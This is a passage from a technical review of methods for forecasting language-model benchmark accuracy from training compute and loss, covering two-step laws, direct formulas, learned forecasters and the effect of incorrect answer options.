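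The formula for the first step also seemed to fit TaskCE poorly. For both the smallest and the largest ladder models, it tended to underestimate performance after the shortest training runs and overestimate it after the longest. Such systematic errors are likely to grow under extrapolation.

This experiment is a weak test of modelling incorrect options. A TaskCE of 0.65 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.65, or 0.52, for the correct option, which is very low for a model that gets 83% of the questions right. This is probably because the losses are per byte. Dividing by length shrinks the differences between options, which pushes their probabilities towards equality and squeezes TaskCE into a narrow range. The experiment also predicted a single average for the whole benchmark, while Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a separate scaling law for every option.

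Another variation replaced task loss with language modelling loss on web text from C4. It had the lowest average error of the three and did far better on the ARC benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have over 10,000 questions each and so give more reliable results. They also suspect that C4 resembles some of the benchmarks. These reasons are sensible, but the best choice in the table varies from task to task, and a forecaster has to choose before seeing the target model's score.

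Predicting task loss from total compute, instead of from parameters and tokens separately, raised the error in predicted MMLU loss from 1.3% to 4.3% for the smaller target model. On the ARC benchmarks, though, this simpler method was more accurate.

Bhagia and colleagues merged the two steps into one formula that goes straight from parameters and tokens to accuracy. In the main text they report an average error of over 30 points, but in the appendix they say only that errors were higher on four of the eight benchmarks. These statements are hard to reconcile, since the errors on those four would have to average more than 50 points. The merged formula has seven constants, which they could fit only to the 16 finished runs. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not change with model size.

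### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

A year later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had much better results with a direct formula. It has only two constants per benchmark:

−log Q = A / C^α

where C is the training compute and Q the accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero:

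Q = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Solving for Q gives exp(−A/C^α), which rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off towards one. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, which replaces Q with its square root. A model with a rescaled accuracy of 10% would then rise to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% over four such increases. The exact-match formula in the 2023 paper on emergent abilities has the same shape, but Krajewski and colleagues chose theirs because it fitted the data and do not claim to know why it works.

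The formula applies at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, in this case 20. The researchers, from Apple, ran 130 experiments in total at five different ratios, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. For the main test they used only runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP for fitting, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. They left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance. The average errors were:

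| Benchmark | Error in points | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 1.9% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 7.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.4% |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 3.5% |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| Average | 2.0 | 4.7% |

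Several of these benchmarks have no listed options because they ask the model to write an answer. A more flexible formula, which allows the trend to bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points. It was more accurate than the simpler formula on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the evidence for the simpler one is not overwhelming.

When the ratio of tokens to parameters varies, Krajewski and colleagues use

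−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They fitted it without the largest runs or those with the most tokens per parameter (160). The average error on these held-out runs was 1.8 points, about twice the error on the runs used for fitting.

Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-step laws are less accurate because the second step magnifies the errors of the first. They tested this by fitting two-step laws to their own runs and making the same kind of forecast. The direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for a two-step law with a sigmoid and 4.4 for one with a straight line. They describe these as averages over all benchmarks, but the figures for the direct formula exactly match the average over just five: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag.

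They also say that two-step laws often fit the known runs better than the direct formula but extrapolate worse, which would point to compounding errors. In their averages, however, the sigmoid version of the two-step law explained less of the variation in the known runs (97.4%) than the direct formula did (98.6%), so the two-step law may have been a poorer fit from the start.

The ladder study gives better evidence that the errors compound, because it reports the two steps separately. For the 7-billion-parameter target, the accuracy forecast was worse with the predicted loss than with the real loss on six of the eight benchmarks. On the other two, PIQA and Social IQa, it was better because the errors of the two steps partly cancelled.

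The direct formula is also less sensitive to error in its input. If −log Q is off by 5%, the rescaled accuracy changes by at most about 1.8 points. In the worked example, a 5% error in task loss changes accuracy by 8.8 points. The direct formula may still not give better forecasts, since −log Q may be harder to predict than task loss.

The direct formula has several limits, most of which Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only one kind of architecture and training recipe, and fine-tuning could change the trends. The constants depend on the training data. When they trained on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. The basic version assumes accuracy will eventually reach 100%, which mislabelled questions can prevent. Forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks.

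### Learning to extrapolate from earlier training runs

Every method so far assumes that a particular formula describes the trend. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast accuracy from examples of how other models had improved. It has 19.5 million parameters and takes three kinds of input:

- the model's accuracy on the benchmark at each earlier checkpoint
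- the amount of compute between these checkpoints, and between the last one and the point to forecast
- the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, as a list instead of an average

The output is a range of possible accuracies, with the middle value as the forecast.

The network needs the earlier accuracy readings because nothing else in its input identifies the benchmark. Without them, it would make the same forecast for HellaSwag and MMLU. The readings also let it forecast benchmarks that were not in its training data. When Hu and colleagues held back 13 of the 66 benchmarks, the network had a lower error on those 13 than logistic curves fitted to them.

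The training data came from 144 public runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 sets of training text. The tests used runs with new random starting values, a new set of training text, and new model families with up to 12 billion parameters. In each test the network received accuracies from the first 20% of the run and forecast the rest. Its mean absolute error over the 66 benchmarks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert average loss into accuracy.

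In one respect, this comparison favours the logistic curves, because Hu and colleagues gave them the real future loss, which a forecaster would have to predict. But the curves had no accuracy readings from the run being forecast, so unlike the network, they could not use early scores to detect that a new model was better at a task than its loss suggested. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on the new model families as on runs that differed only in their random starting values. The new families had different training data, so the same loss may well have corresponded to a different score.

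A version of the network without token probabilities achieved about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curves, so most of NeuNeu's advantage comes from the early scores and a flexible way of extending them. Giving the network average probabilities instead of the full list did not help, which supports the claim that averaging discards useful information. Hu and colleagues' main comparison includes the average score from past runs but not a forecast that repeats the last known score, which would be a natural addition because many small models improve slowly on many benchmarks.

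A developer may care more about which of two runs will end up better. From the first 20% of each run, NeuNeu correctly predicted the better run 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. NeuNeu also gives a usable measure of its uncertainty, as 77.6% of actual scores fell within a range meant to contain 80%.

### What the methods need and how far they reach

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Target's compute relative to the largest run used | Error |
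|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, two steps | Small runs at many sizes and budgets, plus older and larger models for the second step | 3,800 times in the first step, about 50 in the second | "Slightly" too low on one benchmark |
| Bhagia and colleagues, two steps | 16 small runs with the target's data | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points on eight benchmarks |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | Many runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters, all above chance | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on twelve benchmarks |
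| Hu and colleagues, learned | Past runs of other models, plus the first 20% of the target's own run | Up to 5 times, within one run | 1.99 points on 66 benchmarks |

The methods with lower errors in the last column also extrapolated over a much smaller range of compute, so the errors can't be used to rank the methods. For example, suppose the direct formula forecasts a rescaled accuracy of 37% and its fitted exponent α is wrong by 0.02. The error would be about 1.4 points at 6.7 times the compute, and nearly 4 points at 200 times, which is the distance to the larger ladder target. The direct formula may be better than a two-step law at that distance too, but the published test does not extend that far.

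The methods also suit different decisions. NeuNeu can help a developer decide whether to continue a run that is already a fifth complete, while the ladder can help them decide whether to start one. All of the methods need scores that have begun to change. If every small model guesses on a benchmark, the sigmoid and the direct formula have almost nothing to fit, and NeuNeu has only a flat history of scores to work from.

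## Whether the effect of incorrect options cancels over a whole benchmark

If the unpredictable changes on single questions cancelled out over a whole benchmark, a forecaster who needs only the average score could ignore the incorrect options. Schaeffer and colleagues say that these changes do not "average out", because accuracy and the Brier score are non-linear functions of the probabilities. Moving probability from one incorrect option to another changes the answer only if one of the two was close in probability to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues think this partly explains why benchmark averages have been hard to predict, and they recommend forecasting each question separately.

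Scaling laws that leave out the incorrect options have still predicted benchmark accuracy fairly well. A two-step law predicted MMLU accuracy to within 0.6 points, and Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula was off by an average of two points across twelve benchmarks. These results would be surprising if incorrect options made the average unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues support their contrary claim with reasoning rather than measurements of benchmark averages.

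### Accuracy as a share of positive margins

The accuracy of a model on a benchmark is the share of questions with a margin above zero. Suppose that the margins are roughly normally distributed over the questions, with mean m and spread (standard deviation) s. Then

accuracy = Φ(m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Real margins need not be normal, and the formula has no built-in chance level. With four options, random guessing corresponds to m = −0.67s. But the formula shows which changes in the incorrect options affect the average:

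| Change from the small model to the large one | m | s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the small model) | −0.3 | 1 | 38% |
| The correct option gains 0.6 more than its strongest rival | 0.3 | 1 | 62% |
| Both options gain equally | −0.3 | 1 | 38% |
| Only the spread doubles | −0.3 | 2 | 44% |
| The mean and the spread both double | −0.6 | 2 | 38% |

In the second row, accuracy rises smoothly as m increases, reaching 46% at m = −0.1 and 54% at m = 0.1. The forecaster needs to predict only m and s, not which questions the model will start to answer correctly. In the third row, the incorrect options keep pace with the correct one, so accuracy stalls.

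The last row describes a model that becomes more confident in all its answers, right and wrong. Every margin doubles but keeps its sign, so accuracy stays the same.

The trend in m is also much easier to measure than the trend in a single margin. In the earlier example of eight checkpoints, the slope of one question's margin had a standard error of about 0.11 per tenfold increase in compute. If the errors are independent across 1,000 questions, the standard error of the average slope is about 0.0035.

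### Which fluctuations cancel

Suppose that two models have the same average margin of zero. Each question's margin has a fixed part, with a standard deviation of 1 across the benchmark, and each model adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. On about 20% of the questions, one model will then be right and the other wrong. On a 1,000-question benchmark, about 100 answers change from wrong to right from the first model to the second, and about 100 change from right to wrong. The individual changes are unpredictable, but they mostly cancel, leaving a net difference of typically about 14 questions, or 1.4 points of accuracy.

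The sampling error in a benchmark's accuracy shrinks as the number of questions grows. If the answers are independent, an accuracy of 50% on n questions has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is about 1.5 percentage points for ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions and 0.5 for 10,000. The non-linearity that Schaeffer and colleagues describe does not stop the error from shrinking, because accuracy is an average of ones and zeros.

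Independent fluctuations can still change the average. The model picks the most probable option, so when several incorrect options are nearly tied, random errors are likely to push one of them unusually high. Suppose accuracy is 62%, with m = 0.3 and s = 1, and the three incorrect options on every question are exactly tied. Adding an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each incorrect option's log-probability raises the highest of the three by 0.42 on average, and accuracy falls to about 45%.

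This large effect is probably the strongest argument that fluctuations do not average out. But it makes accuracy hard to forecast only if the size of the fluctuations changes with scale. Forecasters fit a curve to measured accuracies, which already include the effect, so the curve accounts for it if the fluctuations are about as large in the small models as in the target model. The effect is also much weaker when one incorrect option is much more probable than the others, since fluctuations are as likely to lower that option's probability as to raise it.

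Changes shared across questions do not cancel. If a new mixture of training text makes plausible scientific terms more probable, it may strengthen the incorrect options on most science questions at once. A shift of 0.1 in every margin changes an accuracy of 50% by about four points, however many questions the benchmark has. A change in the spread also affects the whole benchmark, so adding questions does not remove its effect. In the table above, doubling the spread raised accuracy because m was negative. At m = 0.3, it would lower accuracy from 62% to 56%.

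The claim that fluctuations do not average out is therefore too general. Independent errors on single questions largely cancel, although they may shift the overall accuracy. Changes shared by many questions do not cancel, and a forecast that ignores the incorrect options will miss them unless they continue a trend already visible in the smaller models' accuracies.

### Signs of regular averages, and of a stall

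One published scaling law has much the same structure as this calculation. *Item Response Scaling Laws* describes accuracy on N questions as

accuracy = (1/N) × sum of σ(d_j × (a × log C + b − z_j)) over all questions j

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1 and C is training compute. The constants a and b turn compute into the model's overall ability, z_j is the difficulty of question j, and d_j is how sharply that question separates strong from weak models. The formula gives only a probability of success on each question, but the average is a smooth curve. The researchers used 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks, and found that ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Once they had estimated the questions' constants from existing models, 50 questions were enough for scaling estimates that ranked models about as well as traditional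 methods or better. This suggests that much of the change between models is common to many questions. A single ability score cannot represent a new model whose incorrect options have become stronger on only some kinds of question, though.

The average may follow a different type of curve from the individual questions. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this for models that make many attempts at each problem. As attempts increase, the chance that all of them fail falls exponentially on each problem, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate follows a power law, which falls more slowly. The difference comes from a small share of problems with extremely low success rates. The paper used the distribution of success rates across problems to forecast the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the usual relative error. Although the setting is different,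 the distribution over questions again determines the average.

How a model ranks the correct prediction against incorrect ones can also follow a regular trend. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) reports that how often the correct next token is among a model's top predictions improved regularly with model size on four datasets and in four model families. This measure ranks the correct token against all the other tokens in the vocabulary. Exam writers choose incorrect options to be tempting, so the ranking of a benchmark's listed options may change less regularly with model size.

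Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned each option of 88,910 multiple-choice questions into a statement. For the photosynthesis question, this would give "Plants take in carbon dioxide for photosynthesis" and three similar sentences with other gases. They counted the statement with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. Across 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, accuracy improved slowly and levelled off well below the best scores that models reached when researchers asked them the questions directly.

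Larger models probably also gave the correct statements a higher probability, so the slow improvement suggests that the probability of the incorrect statements rose nearly as much. Bondielli and colleagues found that, for most models, the average difference in perplexity between the first and second choices was close to zero. This difference does not measure m, because it ignores which statement is correct. The statements also share most of their words, which makes their perplexities similar.

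Ordinary benchmarks should not be expected to show the same stall. In a preliminary test on 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues also scored the answers by likelihood in the usual way, with the question and its options in the prompt. Accuracy then rose with model size much as it did when the models wrote their answers.

### Which likelihood measure predicts best

The calculation cannot show whether shared changes in the incorrect options are large in practice. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *DataDecide*, which compares measures that treat these options differently. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections of training text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Full training used 100 tokens per parameter.

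The researchers used small models to predict which of two collections would produce the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. *Decision accuracy* is the share of the 300 possible pairs for which the prediction is right, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks in the cloze format and averaged the large models' accuracies over the three seeds. Comparing the accuracies of 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80%.

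They then replaced the small models' accuracy with four other measures:

| Measure, averaged over questions | Treatment of the incorrect options | Usefulness at small compute | Usefulness within a factor of ten of the target's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | Ignores them | As good as any other measure or better, in most cases | Often overtaken |
| Total probability of all options | Adds their probabilities | As good as any other measure or better, in most cases | Often overtaken |
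| Normalised probability of the correct option | Divides by the total for all options | Similar to accuracy or worse than the first two | Tends to overtake the first two |
| Margin | Subtracts the most probable one | Similar to accuracy or worse than the first two | Tends to overtake the first two |

The normalised probability is the same as the choice probability except for a length correction. The margin here is a difference between probabilities, not log-probabilities, so it depends on how large the probabilities are as well as on their ratio.

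On some benchmarks, all the measures performed about equally well and improved with compute. On others, the first two were useful even in very small models and hardly improved, while the rest matched them only near the target's compute. The first two measures helped at small scales on five of the ten benchmarks. With continuous measures, decision accuracy on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag exceeded 80% at 0.01% of the target's compute.

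The result for total probability is surprising because this measure rewards a model for giving more probability to wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the measure reflects whether a model was trained on text about the test's subject. A small model that assigns high probability to both "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide" after a question about photosynthesis was probably trained on more science text than one that assigns low probability to both.

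Comparing the correct option with the incorrect ones therefore did not help at small compute, but it often did near the target. The likely reason is a trade-off between noise and relevance. Magnusson and colleagues found that a measure gave better predictions when it varied little between random seeds and a lot between training collections. Using the correct option's probability often reduced the first kind of variation or increased the second. In a very small model, the difference in probability between two options may be mostly noise. In a larger model the difference is clearer, and a measure that leaves it out can favour a collection that makes all the options more probable without improving the answers.

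This test has limited bearing on the dispute because ranking training collections is easier than predicting an accuracy. A measure could rank all 25 collections perfectly without showing whether a model trained on the best one will score 45% or 60%. Magnusson and colleagues also used the small models' values directly, without extrapolating trends in the incorrect options.

They did forecast accuracies with several laws that ignore incorrect options. When they fitted a simple two-step law to all sizes below 1 billion parameters, it missed the large models' accuracies by 3.1 points on average, and the best variant missed by 2.6. These errors are not especially small, given that the target used only about 2.3 times as much compute as the next-largest model. Without a matching forecast that includes the incorrect options, we can't tell how much of the error comes from leaving them out.

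The differences between random seeds are weak evidence that some changes are shared across questions. At the largest size, the standard deviation between runs reached two points for some collections on most of the benchmarks, while independent changes could produce at most about 0.5 points on a benchmark with 10,000 questions. But two points is a maximum over many collections, each with only three runs, and several of the benchmarks are much smaller.

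### Measures based on written solutions

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* found measures that predicted downstream performance better than loss did, without using the listed incorrect options. The researchers run a model over a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record ten quantities at each token, such as the probability of the expert's token, its rank among all possible tokens, and whether it is among the model's top five. Combining each quantity with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 measures. Because the model does not have to write anything, these measures can show how well it follows the solution even when it cannot solve the problem.

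On the 25 training collections from DataDecide, the best of the 80 measures reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Matching that accuracy with small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times more compute. Some of the advantage may come from choosing the best of so many measures.

Another test is closer to an accuracy forecast. The researchers used early checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to fit curves that relate accuracy to one of three predictors: a measure from the expert solutions, loss on web text, or training compute. They then tested each curve on the final checkpoint, after about 18 times as much training. The errors in percentage points were:

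| Benchmark | Expert-solution measure | Loss on web text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
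| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The expert-solution measure more than halved the average error, but it was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. The paper describes the measure's errors on the other five as comparable to the best ones, but they were not on ARC-Easy or OpenBookQA. The results come from a single training run, and the researchers used the early checkpoints to choose a separate measure for each benchmark. The test appears to use the measure's actual value at the final checkpoint. If so, a forecaster would also have to extrapolate the measure. In a separate test on six reasoning benchmarks, the researchers extrapolated it over about a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of 3% of the measure's range.

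Two of the ten quantities, including one called "margin", compare the expert's token with the token to which the model assigns the highest probability at that point in the solution, not with the incorrect options in the question. The most successful measure on the DataDecide models, a weighted version of whether the expert's token is in the top five, also depends on competing tokens. So comparisons with alternatives can be useful, but the study does not test whether the listed incorrect options add anything.

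### A test that could settle the question

The closest existing comparison is the TaskCE version of the model ladder. Its forecasts were worse on average than those of the version without incorrect options, but it was a weak test of modelling them. A better test would compare held-out forecasts made with and without modelling incorrect options, using the same training runs, benchmark questions and scoring rules.

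The DataDecide models would allow this on a small scale. For each of the 25 collections, a researcher could fit the formulas to models with up to 150 million parameters and predict the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model, which used about 50 times as much compute. Three forecasts would be worth comparing:

1. The first extrapolates the likelihood of the correct option and converts it to accuracy.
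2. The second extrapolates the mean and spread of the margins, which takes only two curves per benchmark.
3. The third uses a scaling law for every option of every question, as Schaeffer and colleagues proposed.

The researcher would have to choose the formulas before seeing the large models' scores, and average those scores over the three seeds. If the second forecast beat the first, shared changes in the incorrect options would matter for benchmark accuracy. If the third also beat the second, that would be a reason to model each question separately.

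If neither the second nor the third forecast is more accurate than the first, either the effects of the incorrect options cancel or the trends in their probabilities are too noisy to extrapolate. To find out which, the researcher could repeat the third forecast using the large model's actual probabilities for the incorrect options, while still predicting those for the correct ones. A large improvement would mean that the incorrect options matter but the fitted laws failed to predict their probabilities.

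## Whether equal loss means equal performance

Forecasting a benchmark score from pre-training loss without considering the incorrect options depends on two assumptions. The first is that models with the same loss get about the same score, whatever their size or design. The second is that the curve relating loss to score is regular enough to extend from small models to a larger one. Du and colleagues found evidence for the first in models trained on one mix of text, and Gadre and colleagues found evidence for the second in scores averaged over tasks. Later studies tested both assumptions more widely, and their results seem to conflict at first.

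### A second look at 46 tasks

Gadre and colleagues tested their models on 46 tasks but mainly forecast averages. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to these results and plotted every task separately against loss. In the regular case, the points follow the same kind of exponential curve that Gadre and colleagues had fitted to their averages. It turns into a straight line if one plots the score against the exponential term instead of the loss itself. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a line closely. The researchers sorted the other 28 into five groups:

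| Behaviour | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Non-monotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then rises along an S-shaped curve |

The paper plots every task but gives no numerical rule for assigning tasks to groups. The sorting therefore seems to depend on how the plots look, and the difference between "predictable" and "noisy" is one of degree. Reclassifying five tasks from "noisy" to "predictable" would raise the predictable share from 39% to 50%.

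Many of the tasks were also too hard for the models, which is why Gadre and colleagues had left 29 of the 46 out of their main average. A score near chance will look trendless or noisy whether or not loss predicts it at a larger scale. Tests with few questions add more noise.

The breakthrough group is less of a problem than the others because the two-step laws already use an S-shaped curve. Such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat start, but a forecaster with some points on the rise can fit it. The 39% figure is still a good reason to check a task before relying on a forecast for it. It is a poor estimate of how many benchmarks would behave regularly for larger models, and Lourie, Hu and Cho do not present it as one. They limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties.

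### One benchmark, two trends

A task that scales regularly in one study may not in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of the DataDecide project on the ten tasks both had used. To put both sets of results on the same axis, they measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4. The checkpoints came from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters and covered five collections of training text.

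The two studies' results differed notably on three of the ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, the DataDecide models' scores followed a clean curve, while the trend for Gadre and colleagues' models changed direction. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves had different shapes and the scores scattered around them by different amounts. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Gadre and colleagues' results showed a trend, while DataDecide's showed none.

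The paper explains the BoolQ result by the DataDecide checkpoints covering too narrow a range of losses. If a score rises slowly as loss falls, a small difference in loss changes it by less than the noise does. The BoolQ result is therefore not evidence that the relation between loss and score differs between the two studies.

CommonsenseQA is harder to explain because the two projects used different architectures, prompts, numbers of worked examples and sometimes answer formats. The evaluation program that Gadre and colleagues used also listed fewer options for CommonsenseQA. Removing an incorrect option raises the chance level and can turn a wrong answer into a right one, even if the model and its probabilities stay the same, so some of the disagreement may come from the test rather than the models. The same program had wrong answer labels for another benchmark, Social IQa, in at least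 some of the runs, so the researchers left it out of their analysis.

### Loss on which text?

Comparing losses is straightforward only if the models use the same tokeniser and the same evaluation text. Measuring loss in bits per byte instead of per token removes the need for a shared tokeniser, as bits per character did for Huang and colleagues.

Losses on different training texts can't be converted to a common scale, because some text is inherently harder to predict. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained one model on C4 and a matching one on a version of The Pile, a more varied collection. The C4 model had a loss of 3.17 on C4 and 4.13 on The Pile. The Pile model had a loss of about 3.7 on C4 and 2.75 on The Pile. Each model was better on its own kind of text, and comparing their losses on those texts (3.17 and 2.75) does not show which model is better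 overall.

Researchers therefore measure all the models on one shared validation text, but the choice of text can change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that with C4 as the validation text, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama fell on the same curve for HellaSwag. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages instead, the curves separated and the C4 models looked much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation text, and the C4 models looked better with code.

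The likely reason is that RedPajama contains a good deal of source code and C4 very little. The following invented numbers reproduce the HellaSwag pattern:

| Training text | Model | Loss on web pages | Loss on code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | small | 3.2 | 2.6 | 40% |
| Web pages | large | 2.9 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Web pages and code | small | 3.2 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Web pages and code | large | 2.9 | 1.5 | 50% |

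The two training texts look equally good when compared by loss on web pages. Web pages alone look better when the comparison uses loss on code, because they give a score of 50% at a loss of 2.3 while the mixture gives only 40% at 1.8. Yet the two large models have the same score, and so do the two small ones. Changing the validation text moves the points sideways on the chart but does not change the scores. The reversals would mislead someone who ranked training texts by these curves, but they do not change which text gives the better model for a fixed budget.

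### Training data and the shape of the curve

Mayilvahanan and colleagues set out to find what determines the relation between losses. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from models that they trained themselves and some from public ones. For each set-up, they related the loss on a validation text to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers:

L_test = K × (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

E_val and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new models still fit the original curve.

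Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokeniser had little effect when loss was measured per byte, although one group of public models lay off the curve, perhaps because they used the same parameters to read and predict tokens. Changing the model size, context length, learning rate or learning rate schedule made almost no difference. In most cases, replacing the Llama architecture with Mamba, which does not use attention, also made almost no difference.

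The effect of the data is easy to see in two of the Mamba models. They have the same size and almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that neither was trained on:

| Loss measured on | Trained on The Pile | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.32 | 3.31 |
| HellaSwag | 3.23 | 2.94 |
| PIQA | 4.14 | 3.73 |
| MMLU | 4.51 | 5.04 |
| ARC-Easy | 6.07 | 6.34 |
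| ARC-Challenge | 5.58 | 5.69 |

The C4 model was better on the two tests of everyday common sense, and The Pile model was better on the three sets of exam questions. Their averages over the five benchmarks are nearly equal, so the averages don't show this difference.

The results for architecture vary more than the summary suggests. A Llama and a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that text, but their losses on ARC-Easy were 5.73 and 5.27. That gap is about three times the one between the Mamba model and a slightly smaller Mamba. With the other two training corpora, Llama had the lower ARC-Easy loss, by about 0.1. Architecture may therefore have no consistent effect, but models with equal pre-training loss can still differ considerably on one benchmark.

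### The same curve for every model can still be hard to predict

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with the same training data and similar losses will perform about equally well on downstream tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho conclude that most tasks do not scale predictably. Both conclusions can be right, partly because the two groups measured different things.

The regular curves in *LLMs on the Line* show loss on the correct answer, while the irregular curves in the other paper show task scores such as accuracy. Loss on the correct answer ignores the incorrect options. On ARC-Challenge, one series of Mamba models never did better than chance, yet its loss on the correct answers fit the formula as well as it did on other benchmarks. A forecast of that loss would have been accurate but would not have helped predict when the models would start to choose the right answers. Schaeffer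 and colleagues described this difference between loss and accuracy in their paper on incorrect options.

The two papers also test different assumptions. Suppose that every model with a loss of 3.0 scores 45% on some task, every model with 2.7 scores 35%, and every model with 2.4 scores 55%. Equal loss then means equal performance, regardless of size or architecture, but a forecaster who had seen only the results at the first two losses would have expected the score to keep falling. On inverse, non-monotonic and breakthrough tasks, all models can similarly follow a single curve that is hard to extrapolate.

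On noisy and trendless tasks, however, models with about the same loss get different scores. The cause could be short tests, scores close to chance, or a real difference in ability that loss does not capture, and the plots cannot distinguish between these explanations.

On the role of data, the two papers agree. Both found that a different training corpus gives a different curve.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* provides some direct evidence on accuracy for models trained on related data. It reports per-task results for models with 14 to 600 million parameters, some trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases of it. On every task, accuracy plotted against bits per byte followed a single curve that never changed direction. This supports both assumptions, though only for a few tasks and for models far smaller than those most developers care about.

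### Equal loss before further training

Before releasing a pre-trained model, developers usually *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. Two models with the same pre-training loss can respond differently to fine-tuning.

The oldest of these results is from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), which trained masked language models on artificial text. These models fill in a missing word instead of predicting the next one. The researchers generated the text with known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they nearly reached it. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations. On one task, the classifier was right 49.2% of the time for a model with a loss of 3.204. It was right only 42.3% of the time for a model with the same architecture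 and a loss of 3.206 that the researchers had deliberately trained to have less useful representations. A table of the exact probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss, did worse still, at 39.7%.

This result has little bearing on multiple-choice scores without further training. If two models assign the same probability to every text, cloze scoring will give them identical scores, even if their internal representations differ. Near the minimum loss, all models assign nearly the true probabilities to text of the kind they trained on. The differences the researchers found were in the representations, which matter once someone trains the model further or builds a classifier on it.

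Training a model on more text before fine-tuning can make it worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, about level with a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. They did not see this in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far less text per parameter.

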